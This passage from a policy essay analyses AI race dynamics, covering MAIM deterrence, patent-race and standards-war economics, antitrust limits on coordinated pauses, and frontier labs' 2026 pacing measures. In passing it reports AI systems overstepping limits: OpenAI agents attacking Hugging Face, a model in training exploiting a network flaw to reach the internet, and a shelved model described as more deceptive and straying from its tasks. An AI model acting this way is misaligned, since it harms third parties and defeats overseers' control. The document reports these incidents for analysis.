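Hendrycks and Khoja think this is the wrong test. They say MAIM works by preemption, so it needs neither retaliation nor attribution. In their view, a state will hesitate to start a project that someone is likely to wreck, no matter who. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program.

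The point about retaliation is only partly right. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but the United States and China both have them, so an attacker has to worry about retaliation even if the plan doesn't rely on it. Attribution also matters more than they acknowledge, because their escalation ladder is meant to communicate growing alarm, and a government can't negotiate with an anonymous saboteur.

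### Seeing the danger in time

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states could miss a real breakthrough or attack a harmless project. Chips and data centers are the easiest to watch, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had needed far less computing power than they expected. Spying closely enough to notice new algorithms might also let a state steal them, so its rival can't tell monitoring from an attempt to catch up.

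False alarms could outnumber real ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 percent of a rival's large computing projects are attempts to build superintelligence, and that spies flag 90 percent of those and 10 percent of the harmless projects. Of every 1,000 projects, they would flag 45 dangerous ones and 95 harmless ones. The same problem arises whenever the danger is rare.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a policy of sabotage makes a false alarm more dangerous. Under such a policy, a government that wrongly thinks its rival is close may sabotage the rival's work, when it might otherwise just spend more on its own research.

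Red lines are difficult to enforce for a related reason. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI development, objects that a red line at automated research would leave rivals no later chance to act. A developer can also approach that line in steps too small to justify an attack. OpenAI's research organization, for instance, already relies heavily on AI agents, but humans still take part, so a rival that wanted to enforce the line would have to decide what counted as crossing it.

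In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have a recursion taking months to years to reach superintelligence, which leaves time to respond. They also argue that vague threats can deter. They note that the United States has never specified exactly which cyberattack would provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. This is weak evidence, because rivals may have had other reasons to leave the grid alone. Their better suggestion is to use inspections to support earlier and more precise limits.

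MIRI considers this suggestion circular, since a state would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. It instead proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centers. Outsiders could monitor these activities more easily, but the limits would delay many useful applications, so states would have to give up more to accept them.

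### Whether the threat is strong enough

Deterrence by denial convinces a rival that its project will fail, while deterrence by punishment threatens losses beyond the project itself. MIRI argues that MAIM can't make failure likely enough to deter a rival. Suppose a project costs 10 and superintelligence is worth 100. A state will go ahead if it thinks the project has more than a 10 percent chance of surviving sabotage. If superintelligence is worth 1,000, the threshold falls to 1 percent. The case for MAIM depends on superintelligence being enormously valuable, which implies that sabotage must be almost certain to work.

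Adding punishment makes deterrence easier. If the prize is worth 100 and sabotage brings a further loss of 40, the project needs about a 36 percent chance of surviving to be worth pursuing. But imposing that extra loss would require attacks on other targets, which carry the greatest risk of war.

A state may also decide that attacking a rival's AI projects is too dangerous. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, doubt that the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other country without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a 2018 American policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might prefer the risk of American superintelligence to the risk of attacking.

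Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race. Small attacks would show that larger ones might follow, and the rival would have to divert money from research to protection. The risk of escalation could also deter states without anyone choosing war. Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* illustrates this with Schelling's image of two enemies holding matches in a room full of gasoline. Neither would deliberately strike a match, but each can frighten the other by making an accident more likely. This makes the threat more believable, but it also means that the accident will sometimes happen.

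The outcome might be permanent sabotage instead of restraint, and continual covert attacks between nuclear powers would be a poor substitute for an agreement. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models a single-round game between the United States and China in which the equilibrium is mutual sabotage, although both economies would grow fastest if they cooperated. MIRI reports that in its role-playing exercises, too, the two countries often covertly sabotaged each other's projects, and AI progress slowed but didn't stop. A handful of exercises is thin evidence about real governments.

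### When projects become harder to sabotage

The balance could also change as defenses improve. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect important AI projects to get much better security, including AI systems that find and fix software flaws. If covert sabotage and cyberattacks stopped working, a state could enforce MAIM only by threatening missile strikes. It might then fire on a data center because it wrongly believed a rival was training its most advanced model there. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also expect better algorithms and chips to make large data centers less necessary, so they consider any such regime temporary.

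Hendrycks and Khoja think that heavily protecting an AI project would take a long time and slow the developer down, and that a state which insisted on it would reveal its hostile intentions. Under MAIM, states would therefore leave their projects somewhat exposed. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is a precedent. It limited the superpowers' defenses against each other's missiles and lasted 30 years.

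The precedent is imperfect, however, because missile defenses were expensive, unreliable and useless for anything else, while good computer security also keeps out thieves and terrorists. Barnett and Scher say that security would have to be strong enough to stop such groups from stealing a model but weak enough to let rival governments watch and interfere. That balance seems hard for a company to aim for, especially when its attackers keep improving. Strong security is also a poor sign of hostile intent, because a developer could have innocent reasons for it.

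Some of MAIM's critics want the opposite policy. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD, because the Cold War was stable when neither side could gain by striking first. He proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States disperse and protect its own. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favor resilience, along with ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons.

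Resilience seems safer if AI advances slowly enough for both countries to keep up. If one country could pull far ahead in a few months, resilience would make it harder to stop, and its rival would still fear defeat. The choice between MAIM and resilience therefore depends on how large and lasting a lead could become, an unsettled question on which the models of racing states also depend.

### How AI differs from a weapon

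Governments built nuclear weapons and still control them tightly, but private companies build most advanced AI, for profit, and governments have struggled to keep up. A threat against an AI project is therefore aimed partly at a company, whose managers may know little about the other country's red lines. The government that receives the warning may not be able to stop the company quickly.

Most AI is for civilian use and has spread to almost every industry, whereas nuclear technology has relatively few applications. An attack on a data center could interrupt services that have no connection with superintelligence, and the victim might see it as an attack on the whole economy. Wildeford and Delaney observe that, under current norms, training a model is ordinary business, while firing missiles at a data center would be an act of war.

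AI is easier to copy than nuclear weapons. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years. Soviet spies stole much of the bomb's design, but Soviet industry still had to produce the plutonium. Someone who steals a model's trained parameters can run it right away if they have enough chips. Wildeford and Delaney think China could probably steal a model if it wanted to, which would reduce both the leader's advantage and the reason for attacking the leader. Delaney adds that China's shortage of computing power might keep it behind even with the same models.

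Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, so no single moment would offer complete dominance. By contrast, a nuclear bomb either explodes or doesn't, and the first test in 1945 left little doubt that it worked. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a small, stable lead would give states less reason to attack. But they fear that automated research could turn a lead of a few months into a very large one, and steady progress so far doesn't rule that out.

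The deepest difference is that AI, unlike a warhead, might act on its own. AI agents have already attacked computers that nobody told them to attack. Deterrence assumes an opponent that has something to lose, and *We're all going to die?* asks whether anyone could deter an AI system in the same way as a state. *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (Panda, 2026) starts from an old worry that a third party might deliberately provoke a war between two nuclear powers, and suggests that an AI system could become that third party.

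### What AI negotiators could borrow

The nuclear comparison is more useful for designing agreements than for predicting whether threats will work. Barnett and Scher say that a regime based on sabotage is stable only if each country can detect a dangerous project and respond before it succeeds. Countries can make detection easier by letting others observe them, as members of the Treaty on Open Skies did by allowing reconnaissance flights. They can also lengthen the time a cheater would need by dismantling data centers, much as the naval powers scrapped warships under a 1922 treaty. Both steps would also support an agreement to limit AI, and neither requires a threat of attack.

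Counting data centers would reveal less than counting missile launchers did. A launcher has one purpose, but the same chips can run a chatbot or train a more dangerous model. Biological laboratories pose a similar problem because civilian and military work can look alike from outside. The Biological Weapons Convention tried to ban germ weapons without inspecting laboratories, and it failed to stop the Soviet program. Inspectors of AI facilities would probably need to know what the chips were doing, and companies and governments will be much less willing to disclose that than to let their data centers be counted.

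Crisis communication is easier to set up. The United States and the Soviet Union established a direct link in 1963, after messages between them had traveled slowly during the Cuban missile crisis. A similar link would let a government explain that its AI agents had attacked someone without orders. A government that had ordered the attack would give the same explanation, so it would help if both sides agreed in advance on which records to hand over after an incident.

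Reassurance may matter as much as warning, because a state that expects its rival to crush it has little reason to wait. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) examines how the United States could promise not to abuse a decisive advantage. It finds that rivals would struggle to believe this promise if they were confident that America would both gain the advantage and use it against them, but that the promise would be more useful if they were unsure. Delaney suggests that an AI system's rules should forbid it from helping to overthrow foreign governments and require it to block attempts to build a successor without the same rules. Rivals would need a way to check that the rules were in place, and the United States might not want to accept such strict limits.

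## Comparison with business competition

Because most AI developers are private companies, business rivalry might be a better guide to their behavior than nuclear history. Economists have studied how companies race for patents, keep newcomers out of markets and fight over technical standards. Their work helps explain who keeps racing and who quits, but very little of it allows for a disaster that hurts everyone.

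### More rivals, faster research

Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) models a patent race in which each company makes a single investment in research. A larger investment raises its chance of making the discovery in any given month, and the first to succeed takes the whole prize. With more rivals, each company invests less because it is less likely to win. The discovery still comes sooner on average because more companies are looking for it.

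Suppose a discovery is worth 100 to the company that makes it first, companies discount the future at 10 percent a year, and a company that invested 100 would take a year on average to make the discovery alone. Suppose also that doubling a company's speed takes four times the investment. Two companies would then invest about 12 each, and the discovery would take 17 months on average. Five would invest about 8 each, and it would take nine months, while total investment would rise from about 25 to 38.

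Companies in a race waste much of the money they spend on research. Each company ignores the harm its research does to its rivals' chances of winning, so together they spend more than is best for the industry. The waste in a patent race is mostly duplicated work, but companies racing to AGI may also give up safety.

### When a laggard quits

In Loury's model no company can pull ahead, because past research has no effect on a company's current chances. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) studied races in which experience counts. If two companies would both lose money by racing to the end, and the one that started later can never overtake the other in experience, even a tiny head start can decide the contest. The leader will be the first to reach the point where it is profitable to continue against a rival, and the laggard would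 then have to drop out. Both can foresee this, so the laggard quits at the beginning to save its money.

A company that is behind has more reason to stay in the race if it might overtake the leader. It could get ahead by luck if research has several stages and it completes one of them first. It could also catch up unnoticed if companies see each other's progress only after a delay.

For example, suppose a patent is worth 100, and in each period a company can advance one step for a cost of 5 or sprint two steps for 20. Neither company sees the other's choice until the period ends. The leader has one step to go and the laggard has two. The laggard would sprint for an even chance at the patent if it knew the leader would advance only one step, but would quit if it knew the leader would sprint. In equilibrium both therefore choose at random. The leader sprints 60 percent of the time, and the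 laggard sprints 30 percent of the time and otherwise quits. A laggard that is further behind always quits, and as the delay in seeing a rival's progress approaches zero, any lead becomes enough to make the laggard quit.

Secrecy keeps laggards in a patent race, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model of AI companies it makes a slower pace harder to sustain. A rule that made developers reveal their progress might therefore discourage racing by leading laggards to quit and by making a slower pace easier to sustain, although a laggard's exit also leaves the leader with more market power.

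In other models, laggards slow down but don't quit. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) found that the leader makes more effort than the follower and that efforts rise as the gap narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) reached similar results for a two-stage race. Zizzo's laboratory test found only limited support for the Harris and Vickers model, and Thompson and Kuhn observe that patent-race models make sharply different predictions depending on details such as who has what information.

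A small lead doesn't seem to end the race in frontier AI. Developers that fall behind keep releasing competitive models, perhaps because they hope to leapfrog the leader, or simply because a developer in fifth place can still sell its product. In a patent race, by contrast, the runner-up gets nothing.

### Investing to keep rivals out

A company that is already ahead can also try to stop others from entering its market. Spence (1977), in *Entry, Capacity, Investment and Oligopolistic Pricing*, argued that existing companies can do this by building enough capacity to make entry unprofitable, and that this works partly because the investment is irreversible. Some of the capacity may sit idle unless a rival appears. Dixit (1980), in *The Role of Investment in Entry-Deterrence*, showed that this isn't always possible, because a newcomer will consider whether the incumbent would really use the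 extra capacity after entry.

Holt and Scheffman (1988), in *Strategic Business Behavior and Antitrust*, give an example with an incumbent and one potential rival. If the rival enters, the incumbent can make room by producing less, or fight by producing more and driving down the price. The incumbent can also spend 4 in advance on equipment that cuts its cost per unit from 4 to 2. The table shows each company's profit.

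| | Rival stays out | Rival enters, incumbent makes room | Rival enters, incumbent fights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent without new equipment | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Incumbent with new equipment | 2.5 | −1.5 | −1 |
| Rival | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

Without the equipment, the incumbent would rather make room than fight, so the rival ignores any threat to fight and enters. With it, the incumbent would do better by fighting, so the rival stays out. The incumbent's payoff is then 2.5 instead of 0.5.

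The money has to be sunk, meaning the incumbent can't get it back. If it could resell the equipment for more than 2.5 and return to its old methods, it would do so when the rival entered, and the threat would fail.

Data centers are only partly a sunk cost. A developer can rent its chips to other users, and while computing power is scarce it would recover much of what it spent. The cost of training a model is more completely sunk. Once the model exists, its owner has reason to keep selling it at any price above the cost of running it. This could deter a company that has yet to pay for training, but it won't deter a rival that has already trained its own model, or one whose government doesn't need it to make a profit.

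Heavy investment can backfire. Holt and Scheffman point out that when companies compete by setting prices, one company's lower costs can lead both to charge less, so an incumbent may do better to invest less. Companies also seem to invest to keep rivals out less often than the theory suggests. Incumbents in 38 chemical industries rarely built spare capacity for this purpose. Demand and the hope of building better models probably explain big data-center budgets better than deterrence does. The spending may still hurt rivals by using up scarce chips, and Holt and Scheffman list buying up an input to raise its price among the ways to weaken a competitor.

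### Whether it pays to be first

In a 1988 review, the management scholars Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery traced first-mover advantages to a lead in technology, early control of scarce assets and customers' switching costs. They also explained that followers can win because they can copy the pioneer cheaply and wait to see what customers want, while the pioneer may be slow to give up methods that once worked. Their 1998 retrospective tied the outcome to a company's resources and skills as well as its timing. The effect of timing is therefore hard to measure, because a skilled company may enter early but would have done well anyway.

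In early surveys, pioneers held about 30 percent of their markets, but those surveys mostly covered companies that had survived. In 1993, Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis used historical records to study 50 kinds of product. They found that 47 percent of pioneers had failed and that the average pioneer's market share was only 10 percent. Google entered web search after several rivals. EMI introduced the CT scanner in the early 1970s and lost the market to General Electric and others. Britain's de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner to carry passengers in 1952. It was grounded in 1954 after a series of fatal crashes, and Boeing's later 707 sold far better.

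Given this record, developers should doubt that a few months' lead in chatbots or coding tools will last, especially as rivals copy AI advances quickly. The record is much weaker evidence about recursive self-improvement. Products such as the CT scanner couldn't design their own successors, so business history contains no real test of a lead that builds on itself.

### Standards wars

Some markets favor one winner because customers want what other customers use. *The Art of Standards Wars* (1999), by the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian, examines how rivals with incompatible technologies fight for dominance in such markets.

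Suppose buyers value AI platform A at 10 and platform B at 8. Either is worth 5 more to them if most other buyers choose it, because more software will work with it. A buyer who expects most others to choose B therefore expects to get 13 from B and only 10 from A. If all buyers expect this, they choose B, although they would each get 15 if they all chose A. If switching later costs each buyer more than the 2 they would gain, they will stay with B even if they could all switch together.

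Companies in a standards war therefore try to gain users early and to convince everyone that they will win. They announce products in advance, advertise their allies, and court the makers of complementary products, such as the programs that run on a computer. In 1950 American regulators approved CBS's color television system, whose broadcasts existing black-and-white sets couldn't receive. CBS's rival RCA kept selling black-and-white sets, so each month more households owned one that couldn't receive them. In 1953 the regulators approved a system RCA had championed, which worked with black-and-white sets.

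AI customers are probably less locked in than television owners were, since a software company can often switch to a different model. They could become more locked in as they build agents and tools around one developer's products and store records in them. Giving away an open-weight model is one way to attract the programmers who make those tools.

Companies can also use safety concerns against their rivals. In the 1880s Thomas Edison, who sold direct current, campaigned against George Westinghouse's alternating current by publicizing how easily it could kill. Edison stood to gain from the campaign, but high-voltage alternating current was dangerous. An AI developer's warning about a rival's model can likewise be both self-interested and correct, so the developer's motive is a poor reason to ignore the warning.

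### Who bears the cost of losing

When a company loses a patent race, its owners and staff bear most of the loss, while the public usually gains from a faster discovery. Fudenberg and Koh note that the classic models of preemption and leapfrogging don't include a disaster that harms every company at once, and that adding one changes what their results mean. In an ordinary market, a laggard that leapfrogs the leader benefits customers, but in AI it could mean that the company with the fewest precautions has taken the lead.

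Models of business competition also usually assume the rules are fixed. Governments can subsidize a company that is behind, cut off a leader's supplies or, as happened with color television, change which product is legal. A company that would quit an ordinary race may stay in the AI race because its government wants a national supplier.

Defenders of competition can reply that it also rewards reliability, and the Comet is an example. De Havilland gained little from being first with a jet airliner once its aircraft had crashed. But the Comet's faults showed up within two years, and airlines survived to buy from someone else. With an AI catastrophe, the faults might not show up that soon, and the customers might not survive.

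### Antitrust limits on slowing down

American antitrust law rests on a similar faith in competition. Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most of them under the "rule of reason", which weighs benefits to competition against harms. Others are illegal "per se", whatever their justification, and these normally include deals between competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that a court could treat a coordinated pause as one of these. Even under the rule of reason, safety might not count as a benefit. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

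The legal risk of a pause depends on how it is arranged. A company that pauses on its own faces little risk because it has made no agreement. Separate contracts between each company and a shared auditor who can order pauses are easier to defend than a formal pact between the companies, which is the riskiest design, though one company's failed test could still halt another's work. Felstead points out that commitments, notices, verification and penalties make a pause effective but also help prove that an agreement exists. Measures that make a commitment more credible to rivals may therefore also increase the companies' legal risk.

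Companies have more freedom to cooperate on research than to agree to slow down. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* argues that a court would see a joint promise to slow down very differently from a plan to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable. Existing laws that protect joint research offer only partial protection.

A lawsuit is already testing these limits. On September 18, 2026, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They allege that the companies agreed to slow development, and that the agreement was made largely on September 12, when Amodei published his essay on pacing and the other companies' leaders publicly supported it. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own. They will presumably have to show that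 the public statements were part of an actual agreement, which seems hard to do without private messages that support it.

AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, and the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Anthropic proposed a limited waiver, but OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the companies could work together on safety without one, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. Both could be right, because sharing test results carries much less legal risk than agreeing to limit the pace of development.

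Companies have little official guidance on collaborating with competitors. American Action Forum notes that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on the subject in December 2024. In February 2026, the agencies asked for comments on a replacement. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) surveyed antitrust experts in November and found that most opposed an exemption, while many wanted guidance instead. One expert warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Companies can ask the agencies to review a specific plan, but Just Security says this often takes months. Approval wouldn't fully protect them, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue.

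It is hard to tell how much cooperation antitrust law has prevented. The International Center for Law & Economics notes that a 2025 safety evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic covered only released models, and suggests that antitrust worries may limit work on unreleased ones. But the companies could just as easily have excluded unreleased models to protect their secrets.

Felstead thinks the cleanest solution would be a law requiring developers to stop when their models reach specified capabilities, since obeying it wouldn't be a conspiracy. The law would also bind companies that refused to join a voluntary pact, though an American law could do little about developers in China.

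## What AI developers have done in response to one another

When one AI developer becomes more careful, its rivals may copy it, use the time to get ahead, or carry on as before. Anthropic's "race to the top" depends on rivals copying its safety practices. Amodei hopes to show that a company can build carefully and still succeed commercially, so that others have to compete on safety too.

Rivals have copied some of Anthropic's reporting practices. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets the company's rules for models that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It requires one report on a model's dangerous abilities and another on the safeguards against them. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that both reports parallel Anthropic's policy. But the report on abilities replaced an earlier OpenAI "scorecard", according to OpenAI's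 *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), so the change was partly a renaming. Written procedures are also easy to copy. Keeping a safeguard that puts a company at a disadvantage is harder, and both companies have written rules about when they would do so.

### Rules about less careful rivals

OpenAI's framework requires strong safeguards before the company releases a model with "High" capability, such as one that could help a person with basic training create a known biological weapon. If another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that lowering them won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share evidence that they are stronger.

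OpenAI's promise to stay more careful than its rival limits how far standards could fall. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 8 out of 10 and a rival releases a similar model with safeguards that rate 3. If the other conditions hold, OpenAI could lower its own to 4. A rival with the same rule could not use that cut to justify going below 3, because OpenAI would still be more careful. But a rival without such a rule could drop to 1, and OpenAI could then lower its own safeguards to 2.

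The clause makes more sense for misuse than for AI systems that act on their own. A terrorist who can already use a rival's unprotected model gains little if OpenAI weakens its protections. But if a rival's model might escape its developer's control, a second such model adds another danger. The clause doesn't distinguish between these cases. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework, so the clause may not last.

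The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that pledge in the version it released on February 24, 2026. In a passage that PC Gamer quotes, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others moved ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

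thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a blogger's critique, treats the revision as a matter of broken trust. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, replies that making such specific commitments was a mistake in the first place. Either way, the pledge was weak as a commitment in Schelling's sense, because Anthropic could cancel it by publishing a new version of its own policy.

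Anthropic's argument is stronger against an open-ended pause, in which a company falls further behind every month, than against a short delay. Nine months after the revision, Anthropic announced a short delay without waiting for its rivals. It still takes their behavior into account, and the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

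### The employees' letter and OpenAI's August slowdown

In late July 2026, days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI lab among the signatories. It also reports considerable disagreement among them. Danny Sawyer of Google, for example, thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

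*Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter and Meta declined to comment. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely (Metz and Ghaffary, *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*). None of these responses required the companies to give anything up. John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder who now works at Thinking Machines, thought the letter was useful because it helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Such knowledge could help in a trust dilemma, although a rival's staff may want restraint when its managers don't.

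OpenAI made a larger sacrifice on August 18. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described how the company had slowed down after the Hugging Face attack. For two weeks, it had paused reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on models meant for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. It was also building a system to monitor its models' reasoning, which would need 20 percent more computing power, according to AFP's *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026).

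OpenAI had reasons for this that did not depend on any rival. Its agents had broken into another company, and early tests suggested that its next major model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking. At that level, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development as well as before release.

### Amodei's first essay

*We Must Pace the Frontier* came out 25 days later, on September 12. Amodei proposed three steps:

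- Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking the problem of verification seriously.

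Anthropic committed only to the first step, which it could take alone. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, all expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Altman also promised to let evaluators into OpenAI. He said pacing had been a main topic of discussion at the company "in recent weeks", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. His agreement is therefore poor evidence that the essay changed his mind.

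Agreeing on details was harder. In October Altman described to his staff three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon find it difficult to get every frontier developer to agree on one.

### Letting evaluators in

Both companies acted on their promises about evaluators. In October Anthropic said it had given employee-like access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations, each working within an agreed scope. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

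METR's staff worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. In their first results from this access, they reported that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times) on well-specified tasks, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches. They attributed around 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

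The main risk to a company is exposing its secrets, which also explains why evaluators get less access than employees. thezvi praises both companies for letting evaluators in, but says the promise was not fully kept because they had intellectual property to protect. For pacing, rivals need to know how fast a company is moving more than how it does so, and METR published an estimate of Anthropic's speed. Such an estimate could reassure a rival that had agreed to a limit, but without an agreement, learning that Anthropic had doubled its speed gives a rival another reason to hurry.

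### A shelved model

The most visible thing OpenAI gave up was the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported on September 28 that the company had shelved the release after the model fell short in alignment tests. OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, and said that its new requirements were slowing releases in general.

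In a second incident that month, on September 20, an OpenAI model in training used a flaw in the network's settings to get limited access to the internet. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

Shelving a finished model costs a company more than signing a statement, because it has already paid for the training and has to wait for the revenue. But OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the wait was short. Customers might also have disliked the shelved model. The Wall Street Journal had reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its assigned tasks, and a company would want to fix those faults even if it cared only about sales.

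Altman also said OpenAI would delay its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the company was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, which would give it money to compete during the delay.

### The White House Accord

On September 29 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They committed their companies to four layers of control:

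- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and guard against unintended hacking.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

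The accord has no penalties or means of enforcement, and doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) pointed out. Kumari's *US AI accord* adds that it sets no common method of testing. The accord also places no limit on speed, and audits achieve much less without such a limit in Gan's model. Companies that already had safety teams and outside testers gave up little by signing.

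The accord extended a weaker form of outside checks to companies that had said less about pacing. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, called the commitment to controls and audits a significant step, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). But an auditor who visits occasionally and sees what the company chooses to show is much less useful than an evaluator with employee-like access, and the accord would allow either. Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start".

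### Six weeks and 14 days

In his second essay, on November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The company wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment, and Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reported that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reported that Anthropic had also postponed the general release of some advanced models, while smaller research projects continued.

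Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because leading American developers are often only a few months apart and Chinese ones are generally six to 12 months behind. If "a few months" means three, the delay could use up almost half of a lead over an American rival. It could use up 12 to 23 percent of a lead over a Chinese one. These are upper limits, since Anthropic can use the time for other research and may train the model more efficiently when it starts.

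In his first essay, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. The six-week delay is between 6 and 12 percent of the time he hoped to gain.

Anthropic also adopted a policy of waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Safety work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, so that people can study a model before developers use it to help build the next one.

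A waiting period delays research by less than its length, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. If a new model would make research 20 percent faster, a company that waits 90 days still does the work that would have taken 75 days with the new model, so it loses 15 days. The table shows the loss for other cases.

| Waiting period | Days lost if the new model makes research 20% faster | Days lost if it makes research twice as fast |
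|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 | 7 |
| 60 days | 10 | 30 |
| 90 days | 15 | 45 |

The rule therefore has little effect while each model is only slightly more useful to researchers than the last, and slows development more as AI speeds up its own improvement. This design is sensible if recursive self-improvement is the main danger. It also means Anthropic's current 14-day rule probably hinders the company very little.

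Outsiders can't check most of this. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company decides for itself which research counts as safety work. The best evidence that the delay is real is the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing, in which the company told investors on October 26 that it had put off pretraining a new model for more than a month. Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, since false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk.

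### What competitors released meanwhile

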